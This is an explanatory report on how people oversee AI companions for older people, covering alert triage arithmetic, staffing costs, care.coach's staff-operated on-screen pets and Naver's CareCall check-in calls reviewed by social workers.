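# Human oversight of AI companions for older people: who monitors the conversations and who is called

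## What overseeing a companion involves

An AI companion for older people is a computer system that holds regular, open-ended conversations with its user, usually by voice. It may ask how the user slept, whether they have taken their tablets and how their grandson's exam went. Most companions now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, so no one scripts their replies or can predict where a conversation will lead. Sometimes the user mentions chest pain, a fall that morning or not wanting to wake up. Human oversight means the arrangements by which a person learns of such a remark, judges how urgent it is and acts on it.

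LeadingAge's *AI Companions Are Having a Moment*, an article for the American care providers in that association, lists companions in the form of social robots, voice-activated speakers, apps on a phone or tablet, and services that ring an ordinary telephone. The form affects how a companion can be overseen. A telephone service chooses when it calls, so its operator can have staff on duty during those hours, and an unanswered call may be a sign of trouble. A speaker or tabletop robot is in the room all day, and its owner may talk to it at three in the morning. WTOP's *AI Care Companions for Seniors* (2026), a buyer's guide, warns that some users forget to recharge their devices. Someone monitoring from a distance may not be able to tell a flat battery from a day when the owner didn't talk.

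Families buy companions for a parent who lives alone, often with an app that lets relatives look in. Care homes offer them to residents, and public agencies distribute them. New York State has placed 900 units of ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, a guidance page for professionals, is partly for insurers, specifically the managed-care plans that arrange older people's care. It tells them to have protocols for referring cases and informing families when warning signs appear, such as withdrawal from friends or a sudden change of mood. Who hears about a problem tends to depend on who supplies the companion, and so does how quickly someone can respond. A relative may be at work or asleep when the notification arrives, while a care home has staff on site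 and a city's social workers go home at six.

A shortage of care workers drives much of the demand for AI companions. *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, makes this link directly, and *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, from the National Council on Aging (NCOA), makes it for robots in care homes. Across 31 mostly rich countries, the OECD's *Long-term care workers* counts five paid care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013, although demand for care had grown. Pay is low, the work is hard on body and mind, and more than a third of the workers are part-time. In the United States, PHI (2025), a research and advocacy group for care workers, projects 9.7 million job openings in direct care from 2024 to 2034, of which only about 772,000 are new jobs and the rest come from people leaving.

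*Als niemand belt, doet AI het... en redt levens*, an article in the Dutch magazine ICT&health, estimates how many staff it would take for humans to make the calls. Calling each of the 3.76 million Dutch residents aged 65 or over for five minutes a day would take about 313,000 hours a day, or roughly 63,000 staff who each spend five hours a day on the phone. The article compares this with the calls made by Naver, a South Korean company whose software phones older people and alerts a social worker when it detects something unusual.

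The OECD expects digital tools to supplement care workers and thinks they are unlikely to replace people in the core tasks of care. That limit applies to oversight. Software can hold the conversations and raise an alert when a conversation or a missed call suggests that a person may need help, but someone still has to read the alert, and that person comes from the same limited supply of care workers.

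### The pendant alarm

Remote help for people who live alone is much older than AI companions. It usually takes the form of a pendant alarm, a button worn on a neck cord or wrist strap. The UK government's *Telecare National Action Plan* estimates that two million people in Britain use telecare, which includes pendants and other home alarms and sensors. When the wearer presses the button, a base unit telephones a monitoring centre, where an operator asks over a loudspeaker what is wrong and then rings a neighbour, a relative or an ambulance. East Devon District Council's *How the Home Safeguard system works* promises an answer within 60 seconds. Some councils measure separately how quickly operators answer and how quickly help arrives. According to Gateshead Council's *Our Telecare Services Association (TSA) membership*, the council aims to answer 97.5% of alarm calls within one minute, and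 it managed 97.6% in the year to January 2023. It also aims for a member of staff to reach the house within 45 minutes in 90% of cases. Camden Council, in London, has the same one-minute target and gives equal weight to what operators do after answering a call.

### Four steps

Overseeing a companion involves the same steps as responding to a pendant alarm. Someone or something detects trouble, and a reviewer judges it from the alert, transcript or recording. A responder (a relative, a social worker, a nurse or an ambulance crew) then acts, and afterwards somebody checks that help arrived. Escalation means passing a case from companion to reviewer or from reviewer to responder. Triage means sorting alerts by urgency and deciding who should deal with each.

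A pendant alarm relies mostly on the person in trouble to call for help, and often they don't. Fleming and Brayne (2008), in *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, followed 110 people over 90, most of them in Cambridge, for a year. In 143 falls the person was alone and could not get up, and in 40 of those they lay on the floor for an hour or more. Call alarms were widely available, but in most of these long waits nobody used one. After adjustment for age, sex and mobility, people with severe cognitive impairment had about eight times the odds of a long wait, but the group was small and the true figure could be anywhere from two to 31. *The Personal Emergency Response System as a Technology Innovation*, a review of 33 studies, gives some of the reasons: people cannot press the button, forget to put it on, forget they are wearing it, or cannot let helpers in.

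A companion could close part of this gap because it asks questions. A woman who would never press a button over a tight chest may mention it to a familiar, friendly companion that calls every Tuesday. But the software then has to pick her remark out of everything else she says. LeadingAge says companions need the most careful oversight because of this familiarity, which builds up over months. WTOP also warns that a chatbot filling the gaps in someone's thinking can keep a family from noticing early dementia.

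Detecting a problem does little good if nobody reviews the alert in time. If an alert about slurred speech reaches a social worker's inbox at seven on Friday evening and the social worker doesn't open it until Monday, it is almost useless to someone who has had a stroke.

A response can also fail for practical reasons. *Beyond Adoption*, a study of why people abandon care technologies, describes how pendant alarms usually depend on relatives or neighbours who are free to come, and on a key in a safe box by the door. *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) examines an alarm system in Berlin for people aged 75 and over. Of the 55 alarms that staff coded as emergencies, ten ended with a call to a locksmith, though staff cancelled some of those visits.

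The final check looks like paperwork, and a busy service can easily drop it. If a reviewer leaves a voicemail for the daughter and closes the case, the log shows a successful escalation. But if the daughter is on a plane, only a second call would reveal that this is a missed case, meaning a real need that raised no alert or whose alert nobody acted on.

The steps run one after another, so their success rates multiply. If detection, review and response each work nine times in ten, about 73% of the people in need get help (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Perfect detection would raise that only to 81%, and without a responder nobody would get help, however good the software. The check afterwards can recover some of the cases lost at the response stage, because by then the service knows whom to ring, but it can't help people whose trouble nobody detected.

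### Live oversight and after-the-fact review

Oversight is live if a human can step into the conversation while it is happening, and after-the-fact if a human sees the conversation, or a summary of it, only once it is over. The pendant alarm provides live oversight because the operator and the caller talk to each other. A companion may send an alert during a call, but if no staff member can join before the call ends, staff can only review it afterwards. This is likely when calls last only a few minutes.

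Live monitoring has a large advantage over later review when someone reports chest pain. An operator can ask whether the pain has spread to the arm, tell the caller to unlock the door and stay on the line until the ambulance comes. A reviewer who reads the transcript twenty minutes later has to ring back, and if nobody answers, can't tell whether she is unconscious or in the garden. Someone who eats a little less each week, or mentions her late husband more and more often, shows nothing alarming in any one call, but a reviewer who reads a month of summaries may notice a change that a live listener would miss. NCOA recommends that families do something similar by checking regularly how the older person uses the companion, whether the attachment has become too strong and whether the information is sound.

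Live oversight is expensive because staff hours rise with hours of conversation. One way to limit this is to have software question the person first and pass uncertain cases to staff. *Development of an automated speech recognition interface for personal emergency response systems* (Hamill, Young and colleagues, 2009) describes a prototype alarm that asked yes-or-no questions after a suspected fall to find out whether the person wanted an ambulance, a relative or no help. If it got no reply, or could not make out the reply, it connected the person to a live operator. It reached the right decision in all 12 test dialogues, but these involved only four healthy volunteers aged 20 to 30, so they are weak evidence of how it would work for an injured 85-year-old. Its default of calling an operator when the person is silent is still relevant to companions, because one that raises alerts only on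 worrying words would not alert anyone to silence.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Three numbers describe how well software detects trouble, and people easily confuse them. Sensitivity is the share of calls with a real need that raise an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of calls without a real need that raise one. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern somebody who needs help, and it is the number reviewers experience directly as they work through alerts.

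In an invented example, a service calls each of its 10,000 users twice a week, for a total of 20,000 calls a week. One call in 1,000 reveals an urgent need, so there are 20 such calls a week. The software that monitors the calls has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Calls in one week (invented) | Urgent need | No urgent need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | about 400 | about 418 |
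| No alert | 2 | about 19,580 | about 19,582 |
| Total | 20 | 19,980 | 20,000 |

The software catches 18 of the 20, which sounds good. But those 18 sit among about 418 alerts, so only about 4% of alerts are real. A false-alarm rate of 2% does not mean that 2% of the alerts are false; here 96% of them are. In general, if *p* is the share of calls with a real need, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

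share of alerts that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When needs are as rare as one in 1,000, the share of alerts that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising the sensitivity to 100% increases that share only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% increases it to about 15% and leaves 118 alerts a week, but doing so without missing more needs requires better software. An operator who only raises the existing software's alert threshold will get fewer false alarms but also catch fewer needs. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the software would miss six people in need each week instead of two.

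If each alert takes 15 minutes, enough to read the transcript and perhaps ring the person back, 418 alerts take about 105 hours a week. Three reviewers on 35-hour weeks could just about manage this, each with a caseload of more than 3,000 older people. Listening to every call instead, at three minutes a call, would take 1,000 hours a week, or nearly 29 full-time staff. Reviewing only the alerts saves about nine tenths of that work, but it means nobody hears the other 19,582 calls.

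If one call in twenty goes unanswered and every unanswered call raises an alert, that adds another 1,000 alerts a week, more than twice as many as the conversations produce. An operator therefore has good reason to let the software redial before it alerts anyone.

Records from alarm services suggest that a share of 4% is plausible. Zoellick and colleagues counted 1,897 alarms from 147 people over a year. Half were accidental, and 22, about 1%, were emergencies in which the person needed help. In the Czech Republic, *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* (Janovský, Maška and Hána, 2024) reported 4,409 alarms from 216 people over two years, of which 55% were accidental and 16.6% needed action from the monitoring centre. Needing action is a looser test than being a real emergency, which probably explains part of the difference from Zoellick and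 colleagues' 1%. Most of the American records in *Healthcare utilization in older patients using personal emergency response systems* are equipment tests, but with tests and maintenance left out, accidental presses outnumbered real incidents by about two to one. Hamill and colleagues cite a call-centre manager who put false alarms at up to 85% of calls.

These figures carry over to companions only roughly. An operator can clear an accidental press in seconds, because the person explains that she leaned on the button. It takes longer to clear a line such as "I can't go on like this" in a transcript about a noisy neighbour. One feature of the Berlin system was closer to a companion. Its staff checked a dashboard of motion-sensor data every day and could ring anyone whose routine had changed. These changes led to 14 alarms in the year, all of which resolved without consequences. The system as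 a whole did not measurably reduce hospital admissions or emergency contacts, compared with 708 similar people who did not have it. Its users made little use of it, and the study ran during the pandemic, so this is a poor test of what a well-used service could do. But it does show that a staffed alarm system can generate many alarms without any visible gain in health.

### What alerts do to reviewers

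A reviewer in the invented service handles about 140 alerts in a 35-hour week, of which six are real. This can lead to alarm fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts or answer them late when most are false. The danger is less that reviewers are lazy than that they learn to expect each alert to be false, since about 96% of them are.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's judgement without checking it, including when the system raises no alert. A reviewer may skim a transcript because the software marked the alert as low priority. The bias also affects the calls that no reviewer opens. In the example, 19,582 calls a week raise no alert, and two urgent needs are missed among them. If staff listened to a random 1% of those calls, they would spend about ten hours a week and find a missed need about once a year. That is too few for an operator to work out whether the software's sensitivity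 is 90% or nearer 60%. Reviewing the last few conversations before each known emergency is a better method, but it depends on relatives and hospitals telling the service what happened.

### Cover at night

The figure of 105 hours holds only if reviewers can spread the work evenly. If the invented service makes all its calls on weekdays between nine and five, about ten alerts arrive every hour and keep two or three reviewers busy, with little slack when several urgent ones arrive at once. Almost no alerts arrive at night, but a companion that people can talk to at any hour needs somebody awake at any hour. Staffing one seat day and night takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.8 workers at 35 hours each before leave, or about 5.4 if each is away for six weeks a year through holiday and sickness.

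The staff time needed for round-the-clock review hardly depends on the number of users. A service with 500 users and the same software would get about 21 alerts a week, which would take about five hours to handle, but keeping one reviewer on duty at all times would still take 168 hours. A supplier of that size can share a monitoring centre with others, as alarm services do. It can instead send night-time alerts to the family, who are probably asleep, or tell users to ring the emergency number themselves, which relies on someone who has fallen to recognise the emergency and make the call.

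## care.coach: staff who speak through an on-screen pet

The American company care.coach puts a person into the conversation from the start. Its product is a tablet showing a cartoon dog or cat. A worker, usually in another country, watches the user through the tablet's camera, listens, and types replies that the pet speaks in a synthetic voice. The same worker oversees the conversation live, both noticing and reviewing any trouble. Victor Wang and Shuo Deng, graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created the service under the name GeriJoy. They meant it for people with dementia who would enjoy a pet but could not look after one, according to Kelley's *Move Over Lassie. GeriJoy to the Rescue!* Hospitals, health plans and community care programmes have since bought it for frail older people.

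### A worker's shift

The company calls its workers health advocates. It hires them in Latin America and the Philippines after video interviews and criminal background checks, according to *Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020). An advocate begins a shift by reading a summary of what has happened to each user. She then opens the first user's video and sound, and the pet wakes with a noise. Its eyes stay open for as long as she can see and hear the room. She types a greeting, perhaps asks about lunch, then closes the connection and moves on to the next user. The pet goes back to sleep. A colleague on a later shift can use her notes to follow up, for example by asking how a film was. Users can also start a conversation by touching the screen.

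The best figures on workload come from *A Protocol-Driven, Bedside Digital Conversational Agent to Support Nurse Teams* (Bott, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), a study of the avatar at patients' bedsides in a New York hospital. One advocate could look after 12 or more patients in turn, and up to two at once. On-screen software led the advocate through branching scripts. One script included asking whether the patient needed the toilet, because about half of hospital falls happen in the bathroom or on the way there.

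Advocates checked on each patient about 71 times a day, or once every 20 minutes on average. The checks lasted a little under a minute on average and totalled 61 minutes a day per patient. Even in this labour-intensive service, nobody was watching a given patient for about 96% of the day, and a patient who fell just after a check might lie there until the next one.

A live worker can also fail to listen. Lazar, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Negotiating Relation Work with Telehealth Home Care Companionship Technologies*, followed ten older women who had the tablet at home for three months. They call the product "PetTalk", but the sample matches a GeriJoy trial by the same four researchers. In one logged exchange, a woman said that she was too hot and might talk later, and the worker praised drinking water. She said she couldn't hear because of the fan, and the worker answered "Awesome".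 When she tried to explain again, the worker asked whether she had taken her medication. Participants suspected that workers had scripts or were distracted by talking to several people at once. They may well have been right about the distraction, since the system lets an advocate handle two users at a time.

### From the worker to a nurse

In the hospital, an advocate who saw a problem phoned the nurse station on the patient's ward, but when the user is at home, the person who responds is further away. Many of care.coach's users belong to PACE, an American programme that gives frail older people medical and social care so that they can stay out of nursing homes. care.coach's *User Guide* for PACE staff, from about 2025, sets out when advocates should phone the care team and when they can email instead.

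| What the advocate learns | Phone call | Email only |
|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar (mg/dL) | Below 80 or above 350 | None specified |
| Blood pressure, upper figure | Below 90 or above 180 | 140 to 180 |
| Blood pressure, lower figure | Below 60 or above 120 | 100 to 120 |
| A fall | If serious | If less serious |

An email summary follows every urgent call, so the care team has a written record. Because the thresholds for calling are fixed numbers, an advocate with no clinical training doesn't have to judge a reading herself, but a blood sugar of 340 triggers no call. Suicidal thoughts are harder to measure against a threshold. Advocates must notify the care team of them, but the guide does not specify a phone call. If a tablet stops working, staff first try to fix the problem with the user and then alert the team.

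A nurse who takes the call can start a video visit to see the user. Unless the user refuses, the tablet answers automatically after ten seconds, which helps when someone can't get out of a chair. Presentation slides from care.coach describe a direct handover from the avatar to such a visit. The company also quotes a PACE participant who felt ill and was stumbling one night, too unwell to think clearly or use her alarm. She told the avatar to get help, and the hospital fitted a pacemaker. The company chose this testimonial, but it describes a situation in which pendant alarms often fail, and a live listener could act on a request in the woman's own words.

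care.coach is more cautious in its legal terms than in its sales material. Its *Medicare Advantage* page, written for private health plans, describes the avatar as a "direct notifier of any emergencies", with the advocate phoning the plan's triage line. Its *Terms of Service*, last updated in November 2023, tell customers not to rely on information from the service for emergencies and state that the company accepts no responsibility if one occurs. Advocates are generally not trained as doctors, counsellors or other licensed health professionals. An organisation's own contract can override these terms, so a PACE programme may have negotiated a firmer commitment, but a family that subscribes directly probably has not.

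### The evidence for benefit

Wang, the company's co-founder, co-wrote the hospital study by Bott and colleagues, which included 95 patients over 65. The 41 patients on two wards received an avatar, and the 54 on a third ward did not. The researchers did not assign patients at random. Research assistants visited every patient daily, and visits to the control group lasted about 15 minutes.

Average loneliness, on a scale from 3 to 9, fell from 4.98 to 3.76 in the group with the avatar and from 4.72 to 4.35 in the group without it. This is the study's most convincing result because it compares the two groups directly, although the assistants who asked the questions knew who had an avatar. Symptoms of depression did not differ between the groups.

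The evidence on delirium, an acute confusion common among older inpatients, is weaker, despite a large drop among avatar patients. Delirium fell from 12 of the 29 avatar patients assessed at enrolment to one of 40 at discharge, and from six of 48 to three of 51 in the control group. The researchers compared each group only with its own starting point. Delirium often clears as the underlying illness improves, so a larger drop was possible in the avatar group, which began with far more of it. Nobody in either group developed delirium during the study, so the study can't show that avatars prevent it.

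Falls dropped by 82% on one avatar ward and by 33% on the other, which started halfway through the quarter. They rose by 86% on the control ward. But these rates cover every patient on each ward, including those without an avatar. A ward with 32 patients a day has about 2,900 patient-days in a quarter. The 41 avatar patients stayed about four days each, which is roughly 164 patient-days across both wards. Even if they had all been on one ward, they would have made up less than 6% of its patient-days, so preventing every fall among them could hardly explain an 82% drop. Ordinary variation in a small number of falls is a more likely cause. care.coach nevertheless advertises the system as "clinically validated" to reduce falls by up to 85%. A randomised trial against usual care would be a much better test. Syfrah, a website that copies trial registrations, lists one as completed, with a target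 of 301 participants.

Evidence from people's homes is more limited. *Evaluation of a Digital Companion for Older Adults with Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Demiris, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) reports on a GeriJoy trial with ten women, two of whom dropped out, partly because of technical trouble. Depression scores fell slightly, but there was no control group. Among the women who had grown attached to the pet, anxiety rose from 3.75 to 5 on a 21-point scale, possibly because they were about to lose it. The service could send relatives a log of the conversations, but only one woman invited a family member to take part. Services that rely on relatives to read the logs may have many users who would rather not involve their families.

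For PACE, the company reports 79% fewer emergency-room visits and 74% fewer falls. An earlier care.coach *User Guide*, from the pandemic, reported a 9% drop in emergency visits. The newer guide suggests enrolling people who have had three or more emergency visits in the past three months. People chosen after that many visits tend to have fewer afterwards with or without the service, so a before-and-after comparison will exaggerate the benefit.

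### How much the software has taken over

Lazar and colleagues gathered from press reports that the company planned to replace its workers with AI once the technology allowed, and noted that it had scripted more of the answers since their trial. The pandemic-era guide advertised the avatar as "70% automated", using machine-learning models for conversation. That could mean 70% of messages, minutes or tasks, and the difference matters for safety. A worker who approves a suggested reply still follows the conversation, but perhaps nobody does when the software sends the reply by itself.

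The guide from about 2025 still describes trained advocates operating the avatar, and in June 2026 care.coach's home page still promised daily check-ins from a "real Health Advocate team". Software and staff now divide the work of reminders. By default, software can deliver a reminder at a set time and record the answer. If the care team asks for a "supervised" reminder, an advocate watches the user take the tablets. Without that request, a user who says yes but doesn't take her tablets may be recorded as having taken them.

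Staff are less involved in conversations on the company's newer product, Fara, which uses conversational AI to exchange text messages with older people and can also talk to them through an app. A classifier labelled "Client Needs Immediate Assistance" sends worrying cases to staff. They are on duty day and night, but may never see a message that the classifier does not flag.

### What a human in every conversation costs

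Bott and colleagues call the avatar a low-cost intervention. They estimate that the tablet's wear, its cleaning and its internet connection each cost at most about a dollar a day, but give no figure for the advocates' time, which is probably the largest cost. Lazar and colleagues give a subscription price of about $200 a month, and Portacolone and colleagues about $400. The pandemic-era guide reports 22 minutes of conversation a day, or 11 hours a month. Together, these figures, which come from different years, imply a price of $18 to $36 per hour of conversation. That has to cover the tablet, the mobile connection, technical support and the hours when advocates are waiting for someone to talk to. Portacolone and colleagues say care.coach hires abroad to make the service affordable.

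If each user talked for 22 minutes a day, 10,000 users would need about 25,700 hours of conversation a week. That would take some 730 full-time workers with no idle time between conversations, or over 360 if every worker always spoke to two people at once. The invented service in the previous section needed three reviewers for the same number of users. Automation lowers the cost only to the extent that workers stop attending to conversations, which also removes the live oversight.

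The service may still save money on people whose care is already expensive. The company claims 3.2 fewer home visits a month for each avatar. If so, the savings would cover a $400 fee whenever a visit costs more than $125. Portacolone and colleagues also cite a manager in Boston who reported saving $150,000 on emergency visits. By December 2025, more than a decade after GeriJoy began, care.coach said more than 50 programmes were using its technology. There is a market, but it seems limited to selected frail patients, and the price would be hard to justify for every older person who lives alone.

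### Whether users know that someone is there

Some users know that staff speak through the pet. Bill Langlois, whose on-screen cat is called Sox, knows that workers around the world are watching, listening and typing, according to a newspaper report quoted by Hmm Daily (2019). He told ABC Action News, in *These avatars are helping seniors with medical care*, that he used to panic when he couldn't breathe and that Sox now "walks me through it".

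The researchers told the women in the GeriJoy trial that people were speaking through the pet. Most of the women had test scores that suggested mild cognitive impairment, yet they soon worked out that several people were taking turns and came to prefer some over others. One disliked hearing about the pet's dreams of chasing rabbits and wanted to talk to the person instead. Another, who left the trial early, called the device a threat to her "precious, private apartment".

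Some users may never have learned that people were speaking through the pet. Portacolone and colleagues describe a widower with cognitive impairment, first reported on in *Wired*, who grew very close to a dog avatar he named Pony. Reportedly nobody told him about the people behind it, although he had once worked with computers. A care worker who introduced avatars to patients told the researchers that staff "dumb down" the technology and avoid saying that it watches people around the clock, because this would make an anxious person more anxious. She also wondered whether it mattered to someone with cognitive impairment if a person or a computer was talking.

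When Portacolone asked the developer at a seminar in 2018 who was responsible for telling users, he said the avatar introduces itself as "powered by a team of professionals" and a sticker on the tablet mentions audio and video streaming. A listener could easily take those professionals to be the people who built the software. He conceded that the disclosure was "slightly vague", "slightly on purpose", and that the company partly let caregivers decide how to explain the avatar. The later terms of service likewise make the customer responsible for informing the user. The newer guide recommends that PACE programmes obtain a signed consent form, but care.coach does not ask for a copy.

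Bott and colleagues argue that using an animal makes it clear that the avatar is not a doctor or nurse, and that a single character gives patients continuity when staff change. Neither reason requires hiding the worker. Portacolone and colleagues want companions for people with dementia to look like robots and stop declaring affection, because strangers type the pet's "I love you". They also want staff to remind users regularly how the device works, since users may forget an explanation given only at enrolment.

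Whether a user knows that an advocate is speaking through the pet can affect her safety as well as her dignity. A woman who thinks she has a cartoon dog may not realise that she can ask it to call a nurse. She may also tell the dog things she would keep from a stranger. This helps the advocate notice trouble, but a dishonest advocate could take advantage of it by asking about her savings. If she puts the pet to sleep because she wants to be alone, an advocate may still wake it to check on her.

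## Naver's check-in calls in South Korea: social workers who review the calls

CLOVA CareCall, a service from the South Korean internet company Naver, uses software to phone people who live alone, usually once or twice a week, and chat for a few minutes. Staff check the conversations afterwards, whereas at care.coach a worker takes part in every one. Local governments buy CareCall for their residents, who may know the caller by its nickname, "Talking Buddy".

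By August 2024, 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts had adopted CareCall. It had 30,000 users, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’*, a New York Times report from 2026, reports tens of thousands of users. The Japanese city of Izumo has used the service since June 2025, according to Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026).

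### From dialling to follow-up

Municipal staff set up what Naver calls a campaign, choosing whom to call, when, and how often to redial if nobody answers. According to *Manage campaign*, a page of Naver Cloud's user guide, they can also write the greeting and closing words and set the length of the conversation, from one to 20 turns. A language model generates everything else the system says during the call.

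Jo, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI*, describe how the system produced its replies in 2022. Naver had trained its model, HyperCLOVA, on Korean blogs, forums and news articles. Before each reply, the system picked 20 example dialogues relevant to the conversation and gave them to the model along with everything said so far. The model then continued the conversation in the manner of the examples. Naver had also trained it to avoid certain kinds of reply, such as talking as if it were the user's child.

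After the call, classification software goes through the conversation and marks five health measures (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise) as positive, negative or unknown. It also raises an emergency alert if the user mentioned symptoms such as dizziness, chest pain, a high fever or difficulty breathing.

"Unknown" may only mean that the subject never came up. Several local governments asked Naver to make sure calls covered medication, or to build in a dementia questionnaire. The developers told Jo and colleagues that they could not guarantee the service would ask a given question, because further training only makes the question more likely. The service has since gained some set tasks, such as giving disaster warnings, and local hospitals use it to remind patients to take their medicine.

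A web dashboard labels each call "normal", "abnormal" or "emergency alert", and a reviewer can open a record of the conversation and play the audio, according to Naver Cloud's *Campaign status*. The audio is useful because a loud television can interfere with the software, as The Star reports, and because a listener may notice slurred speech or breathlessness that a transcript leaves out.

In one recent case, the screen showed "pain around the chest" in red after a user complained of a fractured rib. After an alert like this, the reviewer checks the transcript and audio, calls the person and, if necessary, asks local officials to step in. She then logs what she did. The dashboard accepts only one follow-up action per call, with up to 500 characters of detail, so a reviewer who logs a voicemail on Monday has to edit that entry after a home visit on Tuesday. If she forgets, other people reading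 the log can't tell whether the user was reached.

Staff review CareCall conversations only after the calls end. The dashboard shows which calls are in progress, but the guide describes no way to join one. Staff can ask for an email notification, which goes out when the campaign ends. An official who relies on the email instead of the dashboard could learn that someone reported chest pain only after the software has finished calling everyone else.

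The process can still be quick enough to help in an emergency. Chung Yun-hee, who is 77 and lives on the outskirts of Seoul, woke up in severe pain one day in late 2024 and was vomiting in her bathroom when CareCall rang. She said she was too sick to talk and hung up. The software alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia. Her doctors told her that she could have been in serious trouble if she had arrived later. In another case, a woman with mild dementia who had wandered off and got lost answered her scheduled call, and officials were able to find her.

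In both cases the call happened to come at the right time. Someone who gets one call a week and falls ill at a random moment will wait an average of three and a half days for the next one. CareCall is therefore better suited to lasting problems, such as poor sleep or an untreated illness, than to a stroke or a fall. In the city of Suncheon, Asia Economy reports, a welfare officer noticed signs of ill health in what a user said during a call and visited the user, who had cirrhosis and needed emergency care.

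### The first version asked about fever

CareCall began in March 2020 to check on people who had been in contact with COVID-19 patients. *CareCall* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Naver and the city of Seongnam, reports that the developers had three days to build the system. The software rang each person twice a day and asked two yes-or-no questions, one about fever and one about coughing or shortness of breath. If somebody reported a symptom, a human inspector read the log or rang back. Staff also received the log when a confidence score and the length of the exchange indicated that the software's interpretation was uncertain.

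Lee and colleagues analysed 13,904 calls from roughly the first three months. In March the software wrongly detected a symptom in 1.95% of turns. Staff corrected its mistakes and the developers retrained it on the corrections. From April to June the rate was 0.72%. Over the whole period the software missed one report of a symptom. Fewer than 2% of calls contained a false alarm, even if every false alarm fell in a different call.

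These results are good, but the task was much easier than the current one. The paper does not give the number of people who actually reported symptoms, so the single miss isn't enough to calculate sensitivity. Users were also required to take the calls, and the software needed only a yes or a no. Even so, older people tended to answer more freely, as every user does in an open-ended conversation, and the software had difficulty classifying their answers.

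The fever version made more than 1.3 million calls in two years, according to Asia Economy's *Naver 'Clova Care Call' Expands to Metropolitan Area Local Governments*. Meanwhile, welfare officials told Naver that many older people were isolated at home and that there were too few staff to call them all. They asked for a version that could hold a conversation. Naver began testing one in Haeundae, a district of Busan, in November 2021. Twenty local governments were trying it by its official launch in May 2022, according to Kang's *Naver Officially Launches 'Clova Care Call'*.

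### Seoul's 14 reviewers

The most detailed account of the reviewers' work comes from Jo and colleagues, who studied a pilot that ran in Seoul from June to August 2022. They report on 34 people. They observed 14 users in focus groups that the city organised, and interviewed five users from those groups, five reviewers and ten developers. Jo was an intern at Naver during the study, and two of the three co-authors worked there. The users in the focus groups had rarely missed a call, so the study includes little from people who disliked the service or stopped using it. The researchers did not read any conversation logs.

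The pilot's 301 users were also younger than most people who receive such calls. They were in their 40s to 60s and lived alone, and most were on poverty benefits. Seoul chose them because this age group had the city's highest share of solitary deaths, in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for some time. People in their 80s may talk to the software differently. The findings about the reviewers' hours and powers depend less on the users' age.

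In many places the municipality's own welfare officers review the calls. Seoul instead hired 14 part-time social workers through a social enterprise that employs retired people. Their job was to check the recordings for emergency alerts and for signs such as skipped meals or poor sleep. If they found a problem, they told their team and rang the user. If they learned anything noteworthy from that conversation, they wrote a report for the social care officials in the user's district.

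The five reviewers in the study each worked 16 hours a week and had a caseload of 20 to 28 people. If all 14 reviewers worked those hours, they had a total of 224 hours a week, or about 45 minutes per user. The software called the interviewed users twice a week for two or three minutes, producing at most six minutes of recordings per person each week. A reviewer with 28 users could listen to every call in full in under three hours a week and have about 13 hours left to phone people and write reports.

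Seoul's ratio gives reviewers a generous amount of time for each user. In the invented service with 10,000 users, reviewers who opened only the alerts had about 38 seconds per user per week. With Seoul's ratio, the same service would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. That is far fewer than the 730 or so that care.coach's method would take, but still a large team for most local governments.

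The reviewers got to know users through the recordings. One learned which users had jobs and friends, and worried more about those who lay in bed all day. Another compared CareCall to a patrol that went ahead and reported back to them. Two learned from the conversations that users had been in hospital, and called them to ask what had happened. A reviewer who opened only the emergency alerts might have missed these hospital stays, because someone who is already home may mention one calmly.

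They also felt that the software spared them a lot of repetitive work. One reviewer with 26 users doubted that she could have rung them all twice a week herself, because people get sidetracked and a call can last half an hour. At that length, the calls would have taken 26 hours a week, and she worked only 16. But most of the users were already getting check-up calls from welfare, health or emergency officials, and these continued during the pilot. The pilot therefore gave people more contact but required more staff time from the city.

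Some of the conversations were awkward to listen to because the 2022 version did not remember earlier calls. It kept asking people with severe back pain whether they had been for a walk, and it treated a long-standing illness as new and suggested seeing a doctor. The reviewers had surveyed users about their health before the pilot, but the software did not use the answers. One user with advanced liver disease needed a doctor to drain fluid from the abdomen, and the calls never asked about it. Naver released a version with long-term memory in September 2022, and by 2026 the software was asking Chung how she was recovering from her operation. Staff can correct or reset what it has stored, such as a misheard diagnosis.

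### Requests the reviewers could not grant

While talking about their lives, users also asked CareCall for lunch deliveries, for someone to go with them to the doctor and for help with medical bills. Some wanted it to get a refrigerator or a fan repaired. When one user kept saying that they were ill, could not afford a doctor and wanted to talk to somebody who could help, the software suggested seeing a doctor.

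Seoul's reviewers could do little when users asked for help such as a meal or an escort. They worked part-time, outside the department that provided social services, and had no authority to arrange either. "I felt really bad, but I couldn't help," one told Jo and colleagues about the people who needed company at the doctor's. Reviewers could sympathise with the user and pass the request to the municipality, which then had to read the report, decide whether the person was eligible and find the money. In the meantime, the user might get another two calls from the same software.

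This step was shorter where welfare officers both reviewed the calls and responded to them. A Naver developer described officers who found requests for food in the logs and enrolled the users in a free lunch programme. However, the officers also had their ordinary work to do. Another developer pointed out that their task was to check whether people were well, and that every complaint about a missing lunch box added to their workload. Naver therefore wanted to limit the service to check-ups.

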